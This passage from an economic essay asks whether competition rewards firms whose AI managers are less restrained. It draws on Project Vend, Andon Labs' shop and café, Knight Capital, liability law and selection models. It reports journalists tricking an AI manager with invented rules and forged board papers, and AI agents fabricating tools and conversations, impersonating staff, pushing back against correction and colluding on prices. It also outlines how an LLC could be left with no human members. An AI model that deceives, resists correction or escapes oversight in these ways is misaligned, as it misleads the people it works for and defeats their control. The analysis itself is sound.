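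Staff at Anthropic also stopped Claudius from hiring a guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. They also stopped a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. The person who stopped it happened to know about the law. An ordinary owner might well have approved the contract, so these cases probably overstate what routine review would catch.

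Reviewers also caused trouble. Andon Labs' staff handled refunds by hand, and once did not respond for more than half an hour while customers were asking for their money. The AI chief executive filled its notes with declarations of catastrophe and created many pointless tasks. Even with regular human intervention, none of the managers in the lab's report made a meaningful profit. Neither company has published how many hours its staff spent supervising, so *C* is unknown for all of these businesses.

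In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal tried Claudius in its newsroom for three weeks. Claudius enforced its rules at first, when only a handful of staff were using it. Then the newspaper gave nearly 70 journalists access. One of them cited an invented company rule and told Claudius to stop charging, and Claudius set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

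A newer model with Seymour in charge held out for a while. Then a reporter produced forged board papers suspending Seymour's authority and all profit-making sales. Claudius passed them on and Seymour accepted them, so everything was free again. A phone call to a real director would have exposed the forgery.

These customers were trying to break the system, some of them for fun, and the models date from 2025. An ordinary shop should see far fewer attacks. But *p* also depends on whether anyone reviews the orders, since people are more likely to attempt fraud when they know nobody does. A firm known to have removed its reviewers could face more fraud than its past records suggest.

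### The shop and the café

The managers of Andon Labs' shop and café were newer and dealt with the public, and many of their mistakes came from forgetting. Luna, the shop's manager, wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it. Stan reports that Luna spent months giving warnings and arranging extra training for a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but took no contractual action. Luna recommended dismissal only after people at the lab had asked it to look up the policy.

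According to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), besides the reminder, a lab staff member told Luna that things kept going wrong on the worker's shifts and asked it to consider whether the worker was the right fit. Andon Labs itself called this a leading question. The episode is therefore better evidence that people pushed Luna to act on a problem it had let continue than that they reviewed a decision Luna had made itself. It also runs against the expectation that a manager under less supervision will be harsher, since the lab's co-founder thought that Luna, left alone, was more lenient than a human manager would have been.

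Other mistakes at the shop had less to do with leniency. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records false statements about the store and a mistaken attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions large unnecessary orders within two weeks of opening, when Luna was predicting a profit in three months. Despite the shop's losses, its staff were content in September, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*.

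At the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of this and of an order for 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a member of the lab's staff blamed the model's limited working memory, telling reporters that Mona completely forgets old orders.

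*Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that Mona had 18,486 of 300,000 kronor left by June. Some of the money went toward setting up the café, and AP (2026) reported more than $5,700 in sales in the first weeks, so unreviewed mistakes explain only part of the loss.

Human approval would be an expensive way to prevent many of these mistakes. Mona once placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. A person reading every order might have noticed, but a program that combines orders to the same supplier would prevent the waste at almost no cost. Another program could compare each order with current stock.

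The baristas were cheaper reviewers than the owner for problems inside the café. They knew there was no stove, and when one of them pointed out that sandwiches made in advance spoiled before anyone bought them, Mona stopped having them made that way. But Mona did not always consult the baristas, and booked an event for 150 people without telling them and arranged a 5 a.m. Sunday delivery when the café was locked.

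### Knight Capital

Some firms removed people from individual decisions long before AI managers existed. Knight Capital, a large US stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to a 2013 US Securities and Exchange Commission order against the firm, a technician had copied new trading software to seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth. When the market opened, old code on that server began sending a flood of unintended orders.

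Before trading began, the system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but staff did not act on them. Once the losses started, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too.

Suppose a second technician could have checked the servers for $1,000, with a 90% chance of spotting the fault. By the break-even rule, that check would pay for itself even if only one software update in 400,000 would otherwise end this way. Outside investors had to rescue Knight within days, and its rival Getco took it over in 2013, so in this case the market did remove a firm that lacked a timely check.

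Knight is an extreme example that people remember because it went so badly, while firms that skipped the same check without harm left no such record. The example also doesn't support having a person approve every decision, since no one could have read orders that left the firm thousands at a time. Knight needed someone to check the software before it went live, an automatic limit on total losses, and a quick way to stop trading. A filter seller whose manager changes 5,000 prices a year could use the same three safeguards on a smaller scale.

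### Checking only some decisions

Selective review does better than both full approval and no review, because most decisions are too small to justify a check but a few are large enough to pay for many checks. It may also raise *d*, because an owner who has to approve fourteen price changes a day will soon approve them without reading, and may do the same with a contract that arrives among them.

The owner has to choose which decisions to review. The manager can refer some to her, and *On Running a Real Business* reports that Luna did so when a checkout tool broke. But a manager can't refer a breach of a policy it has forgotten, and Luna had forgotten its attendance rules. Fixed triggers, such as a spending limit, a new supplier or an action the firm can't undo, are safer because they don't depend on the manager noticing that something is wrong. Skyfall AI's $30 limit on automatic refunds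 is one such trigger. The owner can also check decisions at random to see whether *p* is changing. Reviewing one price change in twenty would cost the filter seller $750 a year.

People who use AI agents for programming have already moved in this direction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had largely switched from approving actions in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. Only 0.8% of actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models appeared irreversible, so reviewing only those would leave nearly all the work uninterrupted. But a firm can't undo a signed contract as easily as a programmer can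 usually undo a bad edit.

Andon Labs describes itself on Y Combinator with the sentence "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." That may be true of a reviewer who approves everything, but in its August 2025 report the lab planned to keep a person on high-stakes actions until the models and its controls could withstand fraud like the MacBook scheme. It also said it could still read nearly every customer conversation but not everything the models wrote, so it used other AI models to search for obvious misconduct. Those models saw only short stretches of text and often couldn't tell whether a claim was true.

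For an ordinary retailer in 2026, *o* is probably between about −2 and 1 points of growth a year. The upper figure applies when the competing firm still approves every routine decision. The lower assumes that, without review, the filter seller also faces a 10% chance each year of a fraud or blunder costing $160,000. *o* measures the effect of cutting oversight in a firm that is already expansionist, where the manager makes large commitments and a missed mistake is therefore more expensive. If half of all deals started falling through during a review, dropping even the contract check would add about 1 point.

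### Managers that resist correction

All these estimates concern an owner who removes approval requirements and can restore them the next day. They don't cover an AI manager that resists correction, for example by hiding records or continuing after the owner tells it to stop.

Ignoring all of the owner's corrections would earn more only if they did more harm than good. Suppose she overrules ten of the manager's decisions a year. If seven of her corrections save $2,000 each and three cost $3,000 each, a manager that ignored all ten would leave the firm $5,000 worse off. A manager that could identify the three mistakes would gain $9,000 by ignoring only those, but it could get much of that by explaining its objections and then doing as she decides. As managers improve and more of her corrections become mistakes, she also has more reason to interfere less. Even a very capable manager would therefore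 need to resist only if the owner wouldn't listen.

No evidence from these businesses shows that AI managers earn more by resisting oversight. The agents running Andon Labs' vending machines never refused maintenance or a shutdown, so there are no resistant agents whose profits could be compared with theirs. When the lab replaced Mona's Gemini model with GPT-5.5, Nextgov/FCW reported a fussier manager but no attempt to prevent the change.

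The cases closest to this question involve lies and evasions. One vending agent, running on GPT-5, made up a tool for preparing Amazon orders and kept defending the story when a lab employee questioned it. It dropped the story after he threatened to shut it down, but without admitting the lie. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius made up a conversation with a nonexistent employee and threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated lab employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department, expecting a better response. None of these reports describes any extra profit from the deception, and in the first two cases a person was trying to correct an obvious error.

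A manager that is hard to remove could still last for years without earning its firm more, like the entrenched executives that Shleifer and Vishny describe. If it made mistakes, the firm would struggle to replace it and lose customers to competitors that could replace their managers.

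## What law, liability and lost trust take back

An invented rival offer may win the loose filter seller a discount this year and cost it a supplier the next. The expected penalty, *c*, measures the later loss. A manager that cares only about money will avoid a piece of misconduct if

*G < P × (F + B)*

where *G* is the gain, *P* the chance of detection, *F* the legal penalty and *B* the profit on lost business. This is the deterrence condition.

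### A price-fixing AI manager

Suppose the loose manager emails two rivals and all three agree to raise their prices by about 4% for a year. The seller's customers overpay by about $40,000, but they also buy slightly fewer filters, so the seller's profit rises by only about $30,000. If the seller reinvests all its profit, that adds 3 percentage points to its growth.

In the United States, the customers can sue for three times the overcharge, or $120,000. If a fine and legal fees add $30,000 and lost business another $50,000, getting caught costs the firm $200,000. Price-fixing is then profitable only if the chance of getting caught is below 15%. At 10%, the expected loss is $20,000 and the firm comes out $10,000 ahead.

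Delay weakens deterrence further. If a firm grows 10% a year and the $200,000 bill comes four years later, it can pay from a larger business. The bill is then equivalent to about $137,000 today, and the break-even chance rises from 15% to 22%.

The condition also assumes that the firm can pay. Limited liability protects the owner's other property, so she can lose only what she has in the firm. If that amount is *A*, the condition for her becomes

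*G < P × (the smaller of F + B and A)*

The table shows the owner's expected profit from the agreement, assuming that she has already withdrawn the $30,000.

| Chance of detection | Firm can pay $200,000 | Owner can lose $100,000 | Owner can lose $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20,000 | $25,000 | $28,750 |
| 15% | $0 | $15,000 | $26,250 |
| 30% | −$30,000 | $0 | $22,500 |
| 100% | −$170,000 | −$70,000 | $5,000 |

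With only $25,000 at stake, the owner profits even if she is certain to be caught. She could keep the amount that low by renting equipment and withdrawing profits every month. Courts can sometimes recover such withdrawals or hold her personally liable, but the customers would first have to pay for another lawsuit.

A penalty that fails to deter the owner may still stop firms with less constrained AI managers from spreading. When a firm closes because it can't pay the penalty, other firms take its market share. Thinly funded firms therefore gain market share as a group only if their owners can reopen quickly, or if new ones open faster than the courts close existing ones.

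### Who answers for the manager

An AI manager can't be a defendant in American, British or EU courts, because the law there doesn't treat AI systems as persons. The firm that uses it is generally liable for what it does. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Under American law, software can also make binding contracts that nobody reviews, so the filter seller's owner can't escape a bad deal by proving that she never saw it.

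The AI developer faces less legal risk than the firm using the AI manager. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules cover software, and they let people injured by a defective AI system claim compensation from its developer without proving negligence. But the rules don't cover a supplier's lost profits. The firm using the manager therefore bears most of the legal cost of commercial dishonesty, and the developer, which trained many of the manager's restrictions into it, will care about that cost mainly if its customers do.

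All of this depends on linking an act to a firm, which gets harder when one AI agent hires others or runs as thousands of copies. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel et al., 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which people would own and AIs would run. Each A-corp would hold the money its AIs need to pursue their goals, so they would share control only with AIs that have the same goals, and the A-corp would respond to fines as a sensible business does. In the deterrence condition, the proposal would raise *P* by linking every act to an identifiable company, and *A* by ensuring that the company has assets to lose. It would do little to raise *A* if an A-corp could operate with almost no money.

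### Cartel law when software sets the prices

Competition authorities have already punished price-fixing that software carried out. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's American marketplace, pleaded guilty to agreeing on prices with other sellers and writing software to apply the agreement. The next year the UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined another poster seller, Trod, for a similar arrangement on Amazon's British site. Trod's partner, GB eye, was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

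People made the agreements in those cases. If AI managers agree on prices by email, as some did in the vending simulation, the emails are evidence of an agreement, and the firms would probably be liable in the same way. The firms' owners may escape prosecution, since criminal charges generally require proof that a person took part. American law can deter a human sales director with up to ten years in prison for price-fixing, but it has no equivalent penalty for an AI manager.

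Leniency for the first firm to confess works at least as well against AI-run cartels as against human-run ones. A manager that breaks truces whenever that is profitable may also report its partners for the same reason, so colluding with it is risky.

Cartel law has a larger gap when there is no agreement. Three AI managers might each learn from watching prices that undercutting brings retaliation, and settle on high prices without communicating. American and EU law prohibit agreements and coordination between competitors, but high prices alone don't prove either. In that case *F* is zero, even if the pattern is easy to detect.

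Shared software falls between these cases. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose program used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents, and the two sides agreed to settle in 2025. California's cartel law has expressly covered shared pricing software since January 2026. Rival firms that rent the same AI model without pooling data are harder to accuse of collusion, even if the model leads them all to similar prices.

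### The EU's human oversight duty

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal limit on removing people from decisions. Developers must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. A firm using such a system must assign someone with the necessary skill, training and authority to oversee it.

This duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed it in July, according to the National Law Review. Developers and users of stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and developers and users of systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). The duty itself is unchanged (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). So in December 2026 a firm faces no penalty under the Act for lacking this kind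 of oversight.

Even from 2027, the duty will cover only part of what an AI manager does. It applies to high-risk uses, which include employment and credit assessment. The rules would cover Mona, the AI manager of the Stockholm café, if it chose whom to hire or dismiss, but not when it ordered napkins. They would not cover the filter seller's prices, advertising or supplier contracts either. The duty also does not require a person to approve each decision in advance. An owner who reviews selected decisions and can stop the manager might well comply.

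The maximum fine for a small firm that breaks these rules is 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, which is $30,000 for the filter seller. With a 10% chance of detection each year, the fine adds 0.3 points to *c*.

Another part of the Act already applies. Mills reports that since August 2026, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system. A supplier's sales staff would therefore know they were bargaining with an AI manager, but not whether it had a rule against lying, which the supplier needs to know when deciding whether to ship on credit.

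### Must a person run the company?

Company law could require human control more broadly, because it applies to every decision a firm makes. In practice it requires little. The Delaware Code, which governs many of America's largest companies, requires every director to be a natural person but lets a company's certificate of incorporation give the board's powers to someone else.

For *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki tested this exception by registering a Delaware corporation that had no board and whose manager was another company. The state accepted the filing, and he concluded that the human board is only a default rule. Other scholars read the provision the same way, but a court might not uphold the filing even though the state accepted it.

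The UK is stricter, since its Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director. That guarantees there is someone who can be sued or disqualified, but not that this person makes the decisions. Oxford Law Blogs (2016) warned that useful autonomous systems could make directors complacent and end up running companies in practice.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor in Florida, has argued since 2014 that an American company could exist with no human members at all. His method uses the limited liability company, or LLC, a flexible form that runs largely on a private operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

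1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever an AI system decides.
3. The founder transfers the system and any property it needs to the company.
4. The founder resigns.

The company then has no members, but it can still own property, sign contracts and sue.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer objects to the last step in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He argues that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left, partly because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition doesn't determine when a company ends. A separate section of the New York statute covers that and allows a company to survive for a time without members, and Virginia's law allows a company to start without any.

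Bayern also has fallbacks in case the courts side with Scherer. The founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both. Or the founder could recruit 1,000 scattered strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 to always vote no. The company would then have members who could never overrule the AI. Such a structure would work if even one state allowed it, because the others normally leave a company's internal affairs to the state that registered it.

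Recognition abroad is less certain. According to Oxford Law Blogs, it is unclear how far other countries would tolerate new uses of foreign company forms. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, looks for variants under English, German and Swiss law.

LoPucki accepts most of Bayern's legal reasoning but fears the result. They disagree about how much danger an ownerless company adds. Bayern argues that it adds little, since an AI system can already do nearly all the same things with one willing human partner. LoPucki answers that a human partner would refuse to do some things, and that prosecutors can threaten that partner with prison while friends and colleagues apply pressure too. He expects ownerless companies to do best in crime, where having nobody to arrest is the greatest advantage.

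Bayern concedes that an ownerless company remains subject to outside regulation, which is the important point for *c*. Customers can still sue the company, regulators can fine it, and a state can dissolve it, so it still risks its assets and its trade. Only the threat to a person disappears, and that threat matters most for companies with too little money to pay a fine.

Competition is unlikely to produce many ownerless companies, because an owner would first have to give a business away. Skyfall and Andon Labs, for example, would gain nothing by giving up theirs. An ownerless company would have nobody to pay dividends to, and in Dutta and Radner's model, firms that never pay dividends have the best chance of survival. But the more likely danger is an owner who keeps the profits and stops overseeing the company.

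### What lost trust has cost

Fines and damages are often the smaller part of a penalty. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined all 585 American enforcement actions for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. They measured the total fall in each firm's share price as the news came out and divided it into three parts.

On average, the firms lost 38% of their market value. About a quarter of the loss only returned the price to what honest accounts would have supported, and about 9% of the loss reflected expected fines and settlements. The researchers attribute the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation, meaning lower future sales and more expensive contracts and finance. Lost reputation cost about 25% of the firm's value before the news, and legal penalties cost about 3%.

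For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, plus $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation. Only 231 of the 585 cases ended in a fine or civil settlement against the firm itself, so most of the firms would seem to have gone unpunished if you counted only those penalties.

Firms that relied more on implicit contracts, meaning understandings no court would enforce, lost more. A filter seller that buys on credit and asks customers to trust its refund promise also depends on such understandings.

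The reputation figure is what remains after the researchers subtract the other parts, so it also includes any overreaction by investors. The study covers only firms that regulators caught. Karpoff and colleagues estimate the chance of detection very roughly by comparing enforcement actions with the number of firms that corrected their accounts. The ratio is 40%, or 80% if half of the corrections were innocent. But firms that falsified their accounts and never corrected them are counted only if regulators caught them, so the true chance could be far lower.

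### Partners and outsiders

How much a firm loses depends heavily on whom it has harmed. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) uses British cases from 2001 to 2011, when regulators usually announced nothing until a case was over and then published the offence and the fine together. Share prices therefore reacted to all the news at once, whereas details of American cases often leak out over years.

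From 341 cases, the researchers kept 40 that involved listed companies, had not leaked and did not coincide with other news. In 26 of them, the firm had harmed its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products or delaying bad news. In the other 14, the firm had harmed outsiders, for example by neglecting checks on money laundering or failing to report trades.

| | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed |
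|---|---|---|
| Cases | 26 | 14 |
| Change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation, as a share of firm value | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Reputational loss, as a share of firm value | 2.31% | None detectable |

Firms that harmed their own customers or investors suffered reputational losses more than seven times as large as the amount they paid out. Firms that harmed outsiders had no detectable reputational loss, although their average fine was larger. The difference makes sense, because a customer who learns that a bank mis-sold mortgages to people like her has a reason to leave, while one who learns that it filed trading reports late can expect the same service as before.

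The result rests on only 14 cases. When the researchers put back 40 cases they had excluded for leaks or mixed news, the average fall for harm to customers and investors shrank to 1.32%, which was statistically significant on only one of their two tests. The firms were also very large, worth more than £23 billion on average, and the study found that bigger firms lost a smaller share of their value. Their size probably explains part of the gap between the loss of about 2% in Britain and 25% in the American accounting cases.

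Evidence on bribery supports the same conclusion. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017), in *Foreign Bribery*, studied firms that American authorities had caught paying bribes abroad. The firms' reputational losses were negligible, and on average the projects they won through bribery did not lose money even after penalties. Firms that escaped detection presumably did better still.

A firm loses business when its AI manager cheats trading partners, but harm to everyone else is mostly left to the law. A rule against lying to suppliers may pay for itself, since suppliers can stop shipping, but a rule against dumping packaging in a river probably won't, because the river's users aren't the firm's customers. The job-seekers Grok 4.5 spammed in Bottleneck Labs' experiment also had no business to withdraw. Competition may therefore favour managers that are honest with partners and careless about outsiders.

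A cartel's customers are trading partners it has cheated, but they can't buy elsewhere if every filter seller joined the agreement. *B* could then be close to zero, and almost all of the penalty would have to come from the law.

An article at VoxEU about the British study concludes that regulators should set much larger penalties for harm to outsiders than for harm to customers. It adds that later fines for rigging interest rates and currency markets were far larger than those of the study period. If regulators follow that advice consistently, the law can penalize firms for harming outsiders when lost trust does not.

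### Ways around the penalty

A firm can escape a bad reputation by changing its name. LoPucki found that registering a new company could take as little as an hour in some places and cost as little as $70. An AI manager makes the rest of the switch easy too, because the owner can copy its instructions, supplier list and website overnight, whereas a human management team would have to agree to start again.

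But the new firm has no reviews, no credit and no regular customers, so changing names limits *B* to the value of the old name. That value is large for a ten-year-old filter seller with thousands of good reviews and almost nothing for one that opened last month. If many cheats reopen under new names, suppliers will also start demanding cash from every newcomer, including the honest ones. The AI model could get a reputation too. Suppliers who learn that a model invents quotes may distrust every firm that uses it, even one with a new name.

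Firms can also make misconduct harder to detect. An AI manager could tell hundreds of suppliers lies that are each too minor to investigate, or refuse refunds only to customers who seem unlikely to complain. If the price-fixing manager cut its chance of detection from 20% to 5%, the agreement would go from losing $10,000 on average to earning $20,000.

LoPucki's main concern is that companies will move to more lenient jurisdictions. American states earn fees from registering companies, and he argues that they compete by removing rules. An ownerless company could also register copies of itself in many places to protect against bans. In his example, ten jurisdictions each have a 90% chance of banning such companies, so one copy survives on average. If the ten decisions are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one copy survives.

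Registering in another place helps a firm escape some laws much more than others. It changes the rules about directors and members, but not cartel, consumer or employment law, which generally apply wherever the customers and workers are. A filter seller that registers abroad and keeps selling in California still has to obey California's rules on refunds. Moving protects the firm mainly if it also keeps its money where Californian courts can't reach it, which is easier for a firm that sells software than for one with a warehouse.

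Lobbying could lower *F* for a whole industry, as Kulveit and colleagues warn. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay of the EU's oversight duty to late technical standards. The bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published their first standard for the high-risk rules only in October 2026. Lobbying may also have contributed to the delay, but small firms like those of Skyfall and Andon Labs had little to do with it. If loose firms came to dominate an industry, they would have the money and the motive to lobby.

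### Records that make detection easier

Misconduct may also be easier to detect when the manager is an AI. A human manager can fix prices over lunch and leave no record, but an AI manager works mostly in text. Its emails, orders and often its written reasoning stay on a server unless someone deletes them. Andon Labs used such records to tell whether a quote was invented or misremembered.

Such records are especially useful for proving intent. American prosecutors had to prove intent in cases of false accounts until a 1977 law removed the requirement, which Karpoff and colleagues say had made the older rules hard to enforce. Cases that still require this proof would be easier to win if the manager had written out its plan in a file. If the records raised the chance of detecting the filter sellers' agreement from 10% to 20%, price-fixing would lose $10,000 on average instead of earning $10,000.

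The records help only if somebody keeps them and an outsider can demand to see them. The owner controls both, and a loose firm has a strong incentive to delete them. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will require firms to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but they don't apply until December 2027 and don't cover ordinary pricing. Six months is also short for a cartel case, since investigators often arrive years after the agreement. A supplier or insurer could ask for more than the law requires, for instance by offering better terms to firms that store their AI manager's messages with a third party.

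### How large the penalty is

For an ordinary retailer whose AI manager lies to suppliers, withholds refunds and misleads customers, *c* is probably between about 0.3 and 5 points of growth a year. The lower figure assumes a 3% yearly chance of serious exposure and a loss of 10% of a year's sales. The upper figure assumes a 10% chance and a loss of half a year's sales. The studies of share prices make losses of this size plausible, but they cover listed companies. The chance of exposure is the weakest number in the estimate, because nobody has measured it for small private firms.

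If the manager harms only outsiders, *c* is likely to be much smaller. A 5% chance of a fine equal to 5% of a year's sales reduces the expected gain by a quarter of a point. At the same chance of detection, the fine would have to be 60% of a year's sales to cancel a gain of 3 points.

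## How fast would an advantage spread?

Suppose the less restrained filter seller still grows 2 percentage points a year faster than its rival after paying for its misconduct. The importance of that lead depends on how quickly it changes the industry. A change that takes three years may be over before the first lawsuit reaches court, while many things could interrupt one that takes a century.

### Selection without intention

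Economists compared competition to natural selection long before there were AI managers. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, whatever their motives and whether or not their owners understand why. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Anyone who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be later, although none of the travellers planned it.

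Alchian argues that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors to survive, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. A restrained manager that makes a profit can therefore survive for years alongside a less constrained one that makes more.

He also warned against mistaking luck for skill, with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So one loosely managed firm lasting a decade proves little unless we know how many similar firms started.

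In 1953 Milton Friedman went further than Alchian, arguing that economists could treat firms as if they maximised profit, because firms that happen to behave that way gain resources and the rest lose them. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* points out that Friedman expected competition to produce the best possible behaviour, whereas Alchian expected the surviving firms only to be better than their rivals. If Friedman was right, competition should eventually remove any restriction that costs a firm money.

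The economist Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his doctoral thesis by building simple models of an evolving industry. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016), he recalls finding that the conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. One difficulty is that selection can't spread a behaviour that firms don't keep. If a firm profits from a practice one year but drops it the next, its growth doesn't spread the practice. This is less of a problem with AI managers than with most human ones, because an AI's instructions stay the same until someone changes them.

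Winter and his co-author Richard Nelson also noted that the most profitable way to run a firm may change with market conditions. In the trust game with suppliers, for example, inventing faults pays only while loose firms make up less than about 31% of the market. A growth difference measured when loose firms are rare may therefore shrink or disappear as they spread.

The source of a firm's money also matters. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) models firms that can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. If the owners are equally patient, a firm that maximises profit drives out one that consistently earns a lower return. In a version of the model where outside investors can fund firms, this result can fail, because investors with mistaken expectations sometimes keep their wealth and go on funding the worse firms. Andon Labs' shop and café already depend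 on their backer in this way, so an AI manager can spread for years because investors are optimistic about it, even if it earns nothing extra.

In 1952 Edith Penrose, an economist who studied how firms grow, objected to the comparison with biology itself. Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, describes two of her reasons: the comparison leaves out what people are trying to do, and it makes the growth of firms look natural and even inevitable, which draws attention away from ethics and public policy. She later became more sympathetic to evolutionary economics.

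Her objection applies most directly to copying. Owners who loosen their AI managers' settings because a rival did are making a decision that new information or a new law could change. They make no such decision when their firms merely grow more slowly than the rival's.

### What growth alone can do

Let *p* be the loose firms' share of the market. If neither kind of firm changes its style, the ratio of loose to restrained sales, *p*/(1 − *p*), rises at rate *s*. At a 10% share the ratio is 1 to 9, and at 50% it is 1 to 1. It has to increase ninefold, so

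*t = ln 9 / s ≈ 2.2 / s*

| Growth difference | Years for loose firms to go from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 110 |
| 10 points | 22 |
| 50 points | 4.4 |

The formula treats growth as continuous. If the firms grow 12% and 10% in yearly steps instead, the shift takes slightly longer, about 122 years. Loose firms that start with 1% of the market and grow 2 percentage points a year faster than the others need about 120 years to reach 10%.

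For an ordinary retailer, the earlier estimates most favourable to loose firms give *s* = 3 + 3 + 1 − 0.3 = 6.7 points. The shift would still take 33 years, and the AI models of 2026 will be obsolete long before then.

In unusual markets, differences in growth alone could spread an advantage quickly. A website that loses 70% of its advertising income by refusing to profile readers could fall behind by tens of percentage points a year, and so could a cautious firm in a market with strong network effects. Selection was also this harsh in Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, which is why 25 rounds were enough to transform it. An ordinary shop whose AI manager is slightly too honest doesn't go bankrupt that quickly.

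### The Price equation

The Price equation separates the effect of faster growth from the effect of firms changing their own behaviour. Let *z* be a firm's looseness, 1 for a loose firm and 0 for a restrained one. Let *w* be the factor by which its sales grow in a year, and Δ*z* the change in its own looseness during that year. If every average is weighted by the firms' sales at the start of the year, then

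*Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄*

The left side is the change in the industry's average looseness, which here is the change in the loose firms' market share. The first term on the right, the growth term, depends on the covariance between growth and looseness, so it is large only if firms differ in looseness and the looser ones grow much faster. The second term is the change in looseness within firms, weighted by each firm's size at the end of the year.

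Suppose loose firms hold 10% of the market and grow 12% in a year, while the rest grow 10%. Average growth is then 10.2%, so *w̄* is 1.102. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.02, or 0.0018. Dividing it by *w̄* gives a growth term of about 0.0016, so loose firms gain about 0.16 percentage points of market share that year.

If a fifth of the restrained firms also switch to the loose style at the end of the year, the second term is 0.9 × 0.2 × 1.10 / 1.102, or about 0.18. Copying then adds about 18 percentage points to the loose style's share, over a hundred times as much as the difference in growth adds.

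The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used the growth term to argue that companies barely evolve in Darwin's sense. According to *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), human intelligence produces the complex features of companies, and bankruptcy or survival adds only a handful of bits of information. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a few rounds of bankruptcy can't produce an accounting department. But they could, in principle, determine whether AI managers may bluff suppliers, because that is a single yes-or-no setting people have already designed. Yudkowsky's argument therefore counts against ruthless AI managers arising through trial and error in markets, but much less against their spreading once somebody has written one.

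### How strongly ordinary markets select

Productivity varies widely among firms in the same industry, which suggests that competition doesn't quickly remove the worse ones. Chad Syverson's 2011 survey *What Determines Productivity?* reports that in a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Studies of China and India have found ratios above five to one.

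According to the survey, a plant typically keeps 60% to 80% of its productivity lead from one year to the next. At that rate, half the lead would be gone in roughly one to three years. Selection through growth needs decades to act on a small advantage, so most leads fade long before they can reshape an industry. A written restriction could last longer than a productivity lead, but its effect on earnings may fade just as quickly.

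Markets also select for more than efficiency. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson studied American plants that made nearly identical products, such as concrete and boxes. They had data on quantities as well as prices, so they could distinguish plants that produced more with the same inputs from plants that only charged more. Both efficiency and strong demand helped plants survive, but differences in demand mattered more. They also found that new plants looked less efficient than they were because they charged less than established ones.

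For AI managers, this means a dollar saved by lying about a rival offer helps a firm grow as much as a dollar saved by packing boxes faster, until someone discovers the lie. It also means customer loyalty can keep a restrained firm in business even if its manager pays slightly more for filters.

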